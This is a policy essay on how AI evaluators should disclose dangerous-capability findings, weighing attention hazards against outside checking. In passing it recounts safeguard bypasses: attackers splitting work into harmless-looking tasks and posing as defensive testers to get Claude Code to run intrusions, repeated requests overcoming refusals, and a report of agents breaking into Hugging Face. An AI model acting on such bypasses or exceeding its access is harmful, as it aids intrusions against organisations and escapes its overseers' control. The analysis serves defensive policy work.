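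One reason for the lack of documented copying may be that the experiment addressed a problem attackers don't have. Bergen quotes the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin, who pointed out in 2022 that a list of chemicals doesn't show that anyone could make them or that they would be stable and effective. Aum Shinrikyo and Islamic State knew of plenty of poisons but struggled to produce them in quantity and purity and to spread them. A state with a working chemical weapons laboratory might find new candidates useful, but it would be unlikely to announce that it had tried, so the lack of documented copying is decent evidence about terrorists but very weak evidence about governments.

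### The AI-run espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described a real attack that the company had detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions in each intrusion. To get round the model's refusals, the attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Passwords that the model reported finding sometimes did not work.

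Anyone who read Anthropic's report learned which product to use, what to use it for, and roughly how to word the requests. Attackers continued to use AI in 2026, but nobody has shown that any of them got the idea from the report. A rise in such attacks after November 2025 would not prove that the report caused it, because the models were also getting better and cheaper, which would have attracted attackers anyway.

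Anthropic's earlier warning probably did not prompt the espionage campaign, although the timing could suggest that it did. In late August 2025, Anthropic published an account of a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. The company detected the espionage campaign about three weeks later. But the spies had built their own software to direct the agent, which probably took longer than three weeks, and a well-funded group could easily have noticed a popular programming tool without reading Anthropic's account.

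People discuss tools and share methods on criminal forums, so an effect might be visible there. A researcher could count posts about the product named in a report before and after publication, and compare them with posts about a similar product that the report didn't mention. No one appears to have published this comparison for the November report or the Urbina experiment. Even a clear jump in posts would show interest rather than attacks, and some of the posts would come from security researchers and journalists.

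### Wanting to and being able to

The limited evidence on how terrorists come to use AI suggests that they hear about it from each other. In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University published interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group. According to CTC Sentinel, they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of Islamic State had come to train them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. Trainers who choose and demonstrate the tools direct students to them more effectively than any published evaluation does, though the trainers may have got the idea from public sources themselves.

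An attacker who turns to AI because of a report may still gain little from using AI. In a May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin accept that language models can make some terrorist activities faster, easier and larger in scale, but find limited evidence that the models fundamentally change terrorism.

In biology, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a laboratory trial in which 153 novices attempted a set of tasks modelled on making a virus. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the set, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the models dated from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence about what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

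Bergen doesn't think the past record is a safe guide. After recounting two decades of exaggerated fears, he argues in CTC Sentinel that AI may lower the barriers that stopped earlier groups. One of his reasons is that this time the alarm comes from the heads of AI companies rather than politicians. That isn't very persuasive, since companies also benefit when people think their products are powerful. His better evidence is a test by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, which put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack.

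That test, which the same journal published in July 2026, is itself a public report that many models will help an attacker. It is far too early to look for its effects. About 17 months passed between Cohen's broadcast and Zawahiri's message, and the public learned of the message only because, after the war, a reporter in Kabul happened to buy computers that contained it. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign is less than a year old. If it gave an attacker an idea, the evidence may be on a computer that nobody has seized yet.

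## What each part of an evaluation report gives away, and who should see it

Evaluators can publish part of an evaluation and withhold the rest. For example, they can print a score without the question, describe a field without naming the model, or tell the developer everything but the public very little. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief on biological evaluations divides 18 kinds of information among its three tiers. In the brief, italics mark the kinds that may belong in a different tier depending on what the evaluators found.

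| Tier | Who sees it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, methods of public benchmarks, profile of participants, *models tested*, *example tasks*, *method of analysis*, *main findings*, results on public benchmarks, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers and other AI developers | *Fully specified threat models*, in-depth methods, *detailed analysis of results*, *ways of enhancing the model* |
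| 3 | Only those who need the information to act, such as the model's developer | *Specific model vulnerabilities*, training data, private datasets |

Eight of the 18 are in italics, and they include nearly everything that would help a reader search: the model, the tasks, the findings and the threat model. The Forum calls its tiers precautionary, meaning that information should reach a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it won't create a hazard. Few dangerous capability findings would pass that test if evaluators applied it literally, because somebody can always learn where to look from a named model's high score.

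Attackers and outside checkers read the same report. The checkers, who might be academics, rival developers or government scientists, use it to find out whether the finding is right. Leaving something out can hinder them more than it hinders attackers.

### The model, the field and the threat

The earlier search example had 20 models and 50 tasks, and one of the 1,000 pairs worked. Suppose the tasks fall into five fields of ten, and each field into five sub-fields of two. The table shows how many tests an attacker should expect to need after reading different parts of a report.

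| What the report gives | Pairs left | Expected tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 500.5 |
| Field | 200 | 100.5 |
| Sub-field | 40 | 20.5 |
| Exact task | 20 | 10.5 |
| Model | 50 | 25.5 |
| Model and field | 10 | 5.5 |
| Model and sub-field | 2 | 1.5 |

Withholding the model's name gives little protection if the report describes the task exactly. An attacker can try the same request on all 20 models, and he will probably start with the strongest, which he can look up in public rankings. Withholding the name helps more when the task description is vague.

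The table probably exaggerates how much naming the field helps an attacker, because it assumes the attacker has no idea where to start. Anyone who thinks of misusing an AI model has already heard of hacking and viruses. A sub-field can be less obvious. The Forum lets evaluators name the sub-field at a high level or, under a footnote, keep it private if the results make it sensitive. If they keep it private, a checker can't tell whether the tests covered the dangerous parts of biology or the easy ones.

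A checker can't repeat the test or compare it with other evidence without knowing which model was tested, and the model's name may not be enough. McCaslin and colleagues want a report to specify which version the evaluators tested and which safeguards were active, because an early version may be weaker than the one on sale and safeguards can hide what a model can do. An attacker can use the same details to judge whether the result is likely to hold for the product he can buy.

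Checkers need a description of the participants to interpret any comparison between groups, but the Forum notes that some evaluators may want to keep it general to reduce attention hazards. If evaluators reported that complete beginners succeeded with a model's help, other beginners would learn that people like them can do it.

The two main guides differ over threat models, descriptions of who might cause harm and how. The Forum puts "fully specified" ones in the second tier, and wants those for the gravest threats to stay mostly private even there. McCaslin and colleagues want an outline of the threat in every report. Their sample text describes a small group with no more than an undergraduate science education and about $15,000, trying to make one of the pathogens that the US government controls most strictly. It identifies laboratory technique as a major barrier for such people. A checker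 can see from this that a quiz on memorised facts would be a poor test. An attacker learns that experts worry about a model's advice on laboratory technique, but doesn't learn which pathogen or technique concerns them.

The Forum doesn't define "fully specified", so the two positions may be compatible. Evaluators could publish an outline like this one and share the individual steps only with trusted readers.

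*Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) argues for more openness in software security. If a company publishes the attacks it has planned for, outsiders can point out the ones it missed. The paper concedes that publication may also make a missed threat easier to find and exploit, but argues that the company would have to fix it eventually anyway. That argument is good for a company that can repair its product within weeks, but weaker for biology, where a missed threat might have no quick fix.

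### Example tasks

A checker can learn more from an example task than from almost anything else in a report. In the bioweapons test that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4, a single example question would have shown whether the model had to recall facts or plan. Reed and colleagues consider the objection that published questions can end up in later models' training data and spoil the test. They answer that one example reveals little of a private benchmark.

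The example can also show an attacker a kind of request that the model handles well and roughly how to word it. Both guides therefore recommend blacking out the dangerous parts. In the sample by McCaslin and colleagues, the question asks for a laboratory protocol, but the pathogen, the trait to be changed and the steps of the answer are missing. A checker can still see how complex the task is, and a note places the question at the 54th percentile of difficulty.

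Redacting examples removes instructions more effectively than it removes clues that help a reader find the failure. *Chain of Risk* (2026), a study of safety failures in models that reason at length before answering, omits procedures, materials and ways of evading detection from its examples. It keeps the model's name, the type of failure and an identifier for each prompt. The remaining text is little use as a recipe, but a reader can still learn from it which model failed and how. If the set of prompts is public, the reader can also use the identifier to find the exact wording.

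### Scores

An attacker can learn from a score how likely a route is to work, and from a table of scores for many models which model to try first. A checker needs more than the score. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its o3 model scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, the same as its predecessor, o1. The test's makers later used their recommended version, in which a model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues point out that the easier version may have hidden a real improvement.

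Comparisons with people matter in the same way. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of that test. Still, the expert scores showed that the results were more serious than they had looked. The scores would also make the results more interesting to attackers, and there is no obvious way to share the comparison with other readers while keeping it from them.

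*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) offers a partial solution. It tests systems against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. It gives each system an overall grade, but reports results for each type of harm and each type of attack only as averages over all the systems. Readers learn which systems are weak in general and which attacks work in general, but an attacker would still have to find out which attack works best on a particular system.

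The benchmark's publisher treated every disclosure as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm rather than the typical one. It expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages for one type of harm. It expects to publish results for each system later for another type, because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to child sexual exploitation would find them valuable. The publisher also released only averages because it could not yet report a margin of error for each system, and a precise-looking number without one could mislead both attackers and defenders.

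### Methods of drawing out the capability

If a report describes how evaluators got a model's best performance, an attacker who reads the description can skip some of the work of getting it. But without the description, a checker can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators gave up early.

The Forum puts these methods in the second tier but records that many experts wanted them public. As a compromise, it suggests in a footnote that evaluators could publish general principles, such as the use of tools, or the number of hours they spent. Even the hours could help an attacker judge how long to keep trying.

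The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that test for a capability from methods that bring out more dangerous capabilities, and regards only the second kind as possibly too sensitive to share. In practice the two overlap, because an evaluator who wants to rule out a capability has to try hard to produce it.

The amount of detail could also depend on the conclusion. According to the Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need the method to check the claim and an attacker gains little from a method that failed. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers may publish only the overall level of risk. This seems sensible for a single report, but a developer that normally publishes details may reveal something by suddenly stopping.

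### Specific weaknesses and the rule on vulnerable models

A description of a specific weakness gives both the model and a method that works on it, so an attacker who reads it has almost nothing left to search for. The Forum puts such weaknesses in the third tier. Evaluators may share them more widely once the developer has fixed the problem, or after a set time such as 12 months. They may tell trusted networks sooner that some model can be exploited, as long as they don't reveal which model or how. Until the details come out, other developers can't easily check whether their own models have the same weakness.

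The Forum also advises that reports not "draw undue attention to especially vulnerable models", meaning models that are particularly good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. It doesn't define "undue". The advice could mean that evaluators should list every model they tested without singling out the worst. That might work for a report that gives only averages across 20 models, but it can't work for a report on one model. If a report includes a full table of scores, readers can see which model scored highest, however neutral the text is.

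The Forum's advice is harder to follow when the model is already public. It says evaluators should name a model if the results could not significantly increase biological risk or if the model is publicly available. Naming a public model is meant to let outside experts help. In a later passage, the Forum says evaluators should not publish which model they tested if it has an exploitable vulnerability that may significantly increase biological risk. It makes no exception there for public models, so a public model with such a vulnerability falls under both rules.

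If the later passage takes priority, the exception for public models has almost no effect, because it would apply mainly to models without serious weaknesses, which evaluators could already name under the first condition. Evaluators could instead name the model without describing the weakness, but the reason for naming it was to get help from outside experts, who would then not know what to fix.

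The two rules fit together best in sequence. Evaluators first tell the developer privately, wait for a fix, and then publicly identify both the model and the weakness. The Forum supports this elsewhere in the brief, where it wants findings about exploitable vulnerabilities kept from the public until someone has fixed the vulnerabilities. This works only if the developer can fix the model.

### Hosted and open-weight models

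A hosted model runs on computers that its developer controls, and people use it over the internet. The developer can add filters, watch for suspicious requests, ban users or withdraw the model, so a report that points attackers to it can stop being useful to them. Attackers who use the model may also be detected, as the spies who used Claude Code were.

None of this works once a developer has released a model's parameters. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 report by the British AI Security Institute, explains that users can strip out the safeguards and run copies on private machines where no one can monitor them. Someone who has the parameters can often easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. A published finding then keeps directing attackers to the capability until defenders close off whatever the model can attack, or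 until a better model makes this one obsolete.

Naming an open-weight model is riskier than naming a hosted one, because neither a private message nor a public report can repair the copies already in circulation. That risk alone doesn't justify naming only hosted models, because the benefits of naming differ too. For a hosted model, a private message to the developer may be enough to get a fix, so the Forum's reason for naming a public model is weaker than it looks, although public naming adds pressure on a slow developer and warns its customers. For an open-weight model, defenders have fewer alternatives to a public report, which can tell them what attackers are able to use and may influence what the developer releases next.

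These considerations favour speaking up about an open-weight model at one point, just before its release. In July 2026 the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (Park, 2026) reports that the assessment came out four days before Moonshot was due to release the parameters on 27 July. Moonshot could still have delayed the release or strengthened the safeguards, but it went ahead. Four days is little time to change such a plan, so this case is weak evidence about what an earlier warning could achieve.

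The test conditions also mean different things for hosted and open-weight models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that, in the Kimi K3 comparison, the agencies tested the American hosted models with their system-level safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. Those scores show what a customer could do after getting past the safeguards. Kimi K3's scores are closer to what anyone who downloads it will get. An attacker who looks only at the ranking could easily pick a model that will refuse the request.

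The same comparison contained results that would discourage an attacker. On 41 tasks involving a component of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20. Publishing what a model can't do helps defenders judge how urgent the danger is. It also steers attackers away from using that model for that purpose, though it may steer them to the stronger ones.

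### A system card and a government report

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has to name the models it describes. Most of what it reports on biology fits the Forum's first tier, including the sub-field, the kinds of test, the scores, and a risk judgement that does not name a pathogen.

The most useful fact for an attacker may be that the restricted Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, which is on general sale. This means the ability he wants is behind the safeguards of a product he can buy. Checkers need this fact too, because it makes the biology scores relevant to the public product, whose safety depends heavily on how well those safeguards work.

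The card's account of the model's mistakes makes attackers less confident that the advice is worth having, which may discourage some of them, but more determined attackers learn from it to double-check doses and quantities. Checkers need to see the mistakes because they are evidence that a high score overstates how much the model helps in practice.

Some of what system cards leave out does not protect the public. There is a security argument for limiting example questions and full methods. But Reed and colleagues found that the three 2025 reports also did not clearly explain what evidence would convince the developer that its judgement was wrong. That explanation would help an attacker very little, and without it a checker loses the best way to hold the company to its claims.

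The British institute's report compares open-weight models with earlier hosted models on hacking tasks. The institute found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattack at the time of testing. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. The institute also tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was weaker on the long attack.

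The institute also published prices. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The institute added that safeguards had barely interfered, and that repeating a request was enough to overcome DeepSeek's occasional refusals. An attacker can learn from this which open-weight model is stronger and which is cheaper, and that neither is likely to keep refusing requests for long.

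The report leaves out the text of the tasks, and it had little to reveal about elicitation methods because the institute made no special effort to get the models' best performance. The rest of the report points readers to capable models with weak safeguards. The Forum advises against this, although its brief covers only biology.

AISI published the report to warn defenders that they have only a few months to prepare before abilities like those of today's best hosted models may be available without the same safeguards. It didn't strictly need to name models to do this. The same report compares its new results with internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which lagged by six to ten months, and it doesn't name those models.

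Readers can download GLM-5.2 and test it themselves, but they have to take the 2025 figure on trust because the report doesn't name the earlier models. The claim that the gap is narrowing rests on both figures, so outsiders can check only half the evidence for the report's most important trend. Leaving out the names of the 2026 models would have done little to hide them, since only a few open-weight models were serious candidates for the top position and the release month alone would have identified GLM-5.2.

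The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more general in its list of key milestones. It reports, for example, that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, without saying which models. A reader who wants to misuse a model learns that the best ones are good at this, which he could probably have guessed.

Evaluators control what is in a report but not what the press repeats. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* opened with a short summary that included both model names, their low cost and how easily their safeguards could be bypassed, which are probably the three facts in the report most useful to an attacker. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the finding in a general newsletter in August. Both were ordinary news coverage. An evaluator who wants to limit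 attention might do more by keeping names and prices out of the report's opening summary than by deleting a table from the appendix, since a checker will read the appendix anyway.

### Sharing among institutes and trusted checkers

Putting information in a restricted tier means fewer people see it, but the attention hazard remains. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American institutes should tell their counterparts abroad. She warns that leaked evaluation results could guide malicious actors towards directions they would not have thought promising. A leaked estimate of how useful a model is for a particular crime might even encourage someone to steal access to the model.

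Her scheme sorts information into three groups based on whether it includes a company's secrets and whether a leak would increase risks to national security or help others build more capable models.

| Group | Examples | What the institutes should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Evaluation standards, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | Share by default |
| "Gray area" | Detailed methods, risk estimates, results on models already released | Decide case by case |
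| "High trust" | Results on unreleased models, access to those models, reports of break-ins at AI companies | Don't share across the network, though perhaps with one close ally |

Results on a model move from the third group to the second when the developer releases it. Thurnherr's main reason is that competitors gain less from a leak after the release. But release increases the attention hazard, because an attacker can act on the results only after gaining access to the model.

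Each additional recipient adds to the risk of a leak. If ten institutes receive a result and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 18%. That may be acceptable for a score, but it is high for a working method of bypassing a safeguard.

McCaslin and colleagues instead rely on a single trusted party, an independent body whose statement the developer publishes in place of sensitive details. Most readers then no longer check the evidence themselves, so the statement's reliability depends heavily on how much that body was able to see.

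*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically have limited access, little technical information and days rather than weeks to test a model. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators under such limits are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Deeper access would help, but evaluators who can retrain a model and inspect its filters also learn how to defeat them, which would be useful to an attacker if it leaked.

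Some evaluators now work inside AI companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to report their findings. It mainly covers the risk from AI agents that companies use internally, but the reporting options would be much the same for a test of misuse.

| What evaluators publish | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
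| Nothing | Nothing | Nobody outside can hold the company to account |
| A statement that the review took place | The company, the purpose and the dates | Readers may mistake a review for a clean result |
| A summary | Scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't weigh the evidence |
| A detailed report | Also the methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions | It takes more work and may expose weaknesses |

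One proposal is to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The AI company could remove sensitive information before publication, but not findings that merely make it look bad. The evaluators would keep control of the text and tell readers whether the redactions affect the report's conclusions.

So far, companies have had more power over redactions than that. When METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, their report explained how significant the redactions were. But as Charnock and colleagues note, OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review. A broader METR report on several companies removed some context without marking each omission, so a checker can't tell whether something was left out for safety or for a company's convenience.

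### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. They graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from other high-risk industries, and the median score was 18%. The frameworks were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do. That vagueness also makes them poor guides for attackers, and they mostly describe procedures rather than test results.

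SB 53 requires a large developer to report, with each new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

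"Public safety" is broad enough to cover an attention hazard, so a company could probably withhold a sub-field or an example task on that ground. It could hardly withhold the model's name, because the report is about that model. The Forum's option of leaving the model unnamed is therefore mainly useful to outside evaluators, who don't have these publication duties.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks. They may remove anything from the summaries that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. This resembles the Forum's tiers, with the AI Office as the trusted reader. It may give attackers less than the Californian rule does, but it could leave academics outside the AI Office with nothing to check.

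The code also requires independent outside evaluations and "appropriate" access for the evaluators, but it doesn't define "appropriate." Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law, according to Charnock and colleagues. Such an auditor could catch an unjustified redaction only if the company let it read the original text.

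## What goes wrong when a finding is withheld

Readers can see that a report is redacted, and can sometimes infer the result from that alone. Withholding a finding also keeps it from people who might have fixed the problem or found that none existed.

### What a redaction gives away

Bostrom argued that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into pursuing it. His example is *Spycatcher* by Peter Wright, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A redaction in an evaluation report can draw attention without the public row a ban causes, because the reader only has to work out when developers redact.

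If developers publish the full result when a model fails a test for a dangerous capability, but black it out when the model passes, a reader who knows this can tell that every blacked-out result is a pass. Each decision looks sensible on its own, since only a passing result would help an attacker.

Developers also redact results for other reasons, such as trade secrets, which makes the inference less certain. The table assumes that one model in five passes the test and that developers redact every pass. It shows how likely it is that a model with a redacted result passed.

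| Share of failures that developers also black out | Chance that a redacted model passed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 5% | 83% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| All | 20% |

The reader learns nothing from a redaction only in the last row, where developers treat passes and failures alike.

A redaction can also show an attacker where to look. In the earlier example with 20 models and 50 tasks, the tasks fell into five fields of ten. If a developer publishes a named model's low scores in four fields and redacts its score in the fifth, an attacker has ten model-task pairs left to test and should expect to need 5.5 tests instead of 500.5. Publishing the high score in the fifth field would have narrowed the search no further.

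Leaving a test out of a report without saying so hides the result only while readers don't expect to see that test. Suppose a score can be low, medium or high. Developers with low scores publish them to look safe, so readers assume that a developer that publishes nothing has a medium or high score. Developers with medium scores don't want readers to think their scores are high, so they publish too. Readers then take silence to mean a high score.

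To avoid this, a developer can announce, before testing a model, that its report will give the field, the kind of test and a short judgement of risk, and that all scores and methods will go only to a government institute. Readers could then infer nothing about the result from what is missing, because the same details would be left out whatever the model did.

Withholding findings makes it harder for outsiders to check developers' results. If one model in five had the dangerous capability, developers would hide the details of four harmless results to protect each dangerous one. They could restore some outside checking by publishing every model's methods after a set delay, whatever the result. The short judgement would still reveal that a model is dangerous, so a fixed format prevents accidental disclosure, but developers must still decide how much to disclose on purpose.

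### Secrecy imposed late

Lewis and colleagues warn that trying to make information secret at a late stage can backfire. A public argument over whether to release something publicises it, and bad actors learn from it which approaches experts consider most dangerous. The argument also gives people who want notoriety a reason to produce similar material.

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu in 2011 and 2012 illustrates this. H5N1 rarely spreads from person to person, but it is often fatal. Lewis and colleagues count 860 confirmed human cases since 2003, of which 454 were fatal. In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus contagious in mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different kind of experiment.

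A US government advisory board then recommended against publishing the two papers as submitted. The Dutch government tried to use export controls, and officials from both countries met repeatedly with scientists and the World Health Organization. Researchers suspended this kind of work for a time. Both papers came out in 2012.

By then, anyone who followed the news knew that the virus could become contagious in mammals and that experts found this alarming enough to suppress. The attempt at secrecy began after the conference talk, too late to keep the central idea private. It is hard to tell how much attention the argument added, because a deadly flu made contagious would have attracted reporters anyway. Lewis and colleagues do not identify anyone who tried to misuse the work.

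The opponents of publication still had the genetic sequences of the modified viruses to protect, which they feared would make a dangerous strain much easier to create. A rediscoverable finding about an AI model often includes few such details, so trying to hide it late would do less good and could draw just as much attention.

Something similar happened in June 2026, just after Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its restricted Mythos model with safeguards against use for hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that the safeguards should have blocked. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised this with senior officials on 11 June. The next day the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users.

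On 13 June, two days after Jassy spoke to officials, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote publicly that the government had been warned that people could jailbreak Fable 5. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported the post the same day. Attackers could therefore learn which model had the weakness and in which field, but not which prompts to use.

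They could not act on it immediately because the model was offline. But the ban also cut off cyber defenders from international partners, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The government lifted the ban on 30 June.

### Proving that a finding exists

Carlini and colleagues had to withhold most of what they found with Mythos Preview because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. That left readers with a large claim they couldn't check. The team partly addressed this by publishing hashes of some of the withheld documents.

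A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. The version they used, SHA-3 with a 224-bit output, produces 56 characters whether the file is one sentence or a whole book. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, or produce a second file that gives the same string.

A researcher who finds a flaw writes it up and publishes only a hash of the document. Once the maintainer has fixed the flaw, the researcher publishes the document itself. Anyone can then compute its hash and compare it with the earlier one. If they match, the researcher had that exact document on the earlier date.

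The April post lists 15 hashes, sorted by type of target, such as web browsers, cryptography libraries and a smartphone lock screen. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document it stands for once disclosure was complete, and in any case within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the people responsible. For flaws it had reported by the day of the post, the deadline was no later than 20 August 2026.

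A hash proves very little until the document is published. Carlini and colleagues concede that the files "could be empty". A company could also publish hundreds of hashes and later reveal only the documents that made it look good, so the promise to release all 15 matters. Fifteen hashes also can't support a claim about thousands of serious flaws. For that claim, the team relied on contractors it had hired, who checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

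The text published with a hash can reveal where the flaw is, even though the hash itself does not. The post says that one of the hashed reports concerns another flaw in FreeBSD. It describes a second flaw only as being in a program that runs virtual machines and is written in a memory-safe language, which probably fits few products. Judging by the April replications, naming only the operating system helps outsiders find a flaw much less than naming the function does.

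If evaluators committed to a whole-number test score from 0 to 100 in this way, anyone could hash all 101 possible values and see which one matched. The usual solution is to add a long random string to the score before hashing it, and to publish both later. Evaluators could also hash their danger thresholds and report format before a test, to prove afterwards that they hadn't changed them on seeing the result.

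### Advertising a restricted model

Anthropic kept the details of most flaws private but publicised the model itself. It wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities", and that it would give this one only to selected organisations. An attacker who read this learned that a powerful hacking tool existed and who had it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called the promotion "fear-based marketing".

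Outsiders were using Anthropic's model Mythos the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report about a handful of people in a private group on the chat service Discord, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location, partly from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Two weeks later the group still had access. Tech Brew (2026) noted in its headline that the group got access before CISA, the US cyber defence agency.

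The claims about hacking probably didn't attract this group. Its members were gathering information about unreleased AI models in general, according to Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026). They reportedly used Mythos only for simple tasks such as making websites. That is weak evidence of harmless intent, since Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* explains that they did so to avoid being noticed. But they got in on the first day, which suggests that they were already watching for a new model. *Fortune* had also reported details of the model before the announcement, after Anthropic left them in a publicly accessible database.

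A request from China is better evidence that Mythos's reputation attracted interest. At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to the model, and they refused. Telecom Live's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model*, which summarises a *New York Times* story, adds that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. A government that follows AI closely might still have heard about the model without the announcement.

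Albergotti also reports that people in the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The claim rests on one unnamed source, and it is unclear which organisation was involved or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House did not mention the suspicion when the two discussed the export controls.

The announcement probably advertised the capability, but silence might not have kept it secret for long. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the 40 or so partner companies probably had access, and that a leak was therefore nearly inevitable. If the news had leaked instead, attackers would have heard about the model while most defenders had received no warning or advice.

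Anthropic could have announced the programme without comparing the model to human hackers. That would have given attackers less reason to want the model, but also given overworked maintainers less reason to drop other work and fix their software. Access for defenders widened gradually. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, reports that the company had put the successor model into its security product and was starting a $35 million fund for open-source software.

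### Errors that outsiders can't correct

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism, and wrote that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise it. They asked the journal to let them keep the toxin's genetic sequence out of public databases so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. The journal agreed because no antitoxin existed yet.

Lewis and colleagues explain that withholding the data severely limited how many laboratories could work on a treatment. It also limited how many could check whether one was needed. When other laboratories received strains of the bacterium, their results contradicted the original papers on both the novelty of the sequence and the antitoxins. The stated reason for withholding the data was therefore wrong, and publishing the data would have helped other laboratories find the error.

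The discoverers' caution was reasonable if they were right about the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues judge that the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, and that at least limited disclosure may have been better on balance. They quote a commentary on the case that calls it unethical to impede rival researchers for "personal, professional, or commercial motives".

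A mistaken claim that an AI model is dangerous could also last longer when the evidence is withheld. If evaluators overestimate a model's abilities on private tests, attackers hear that it is worth trying, and outsiders have no good way to show that it isn't.

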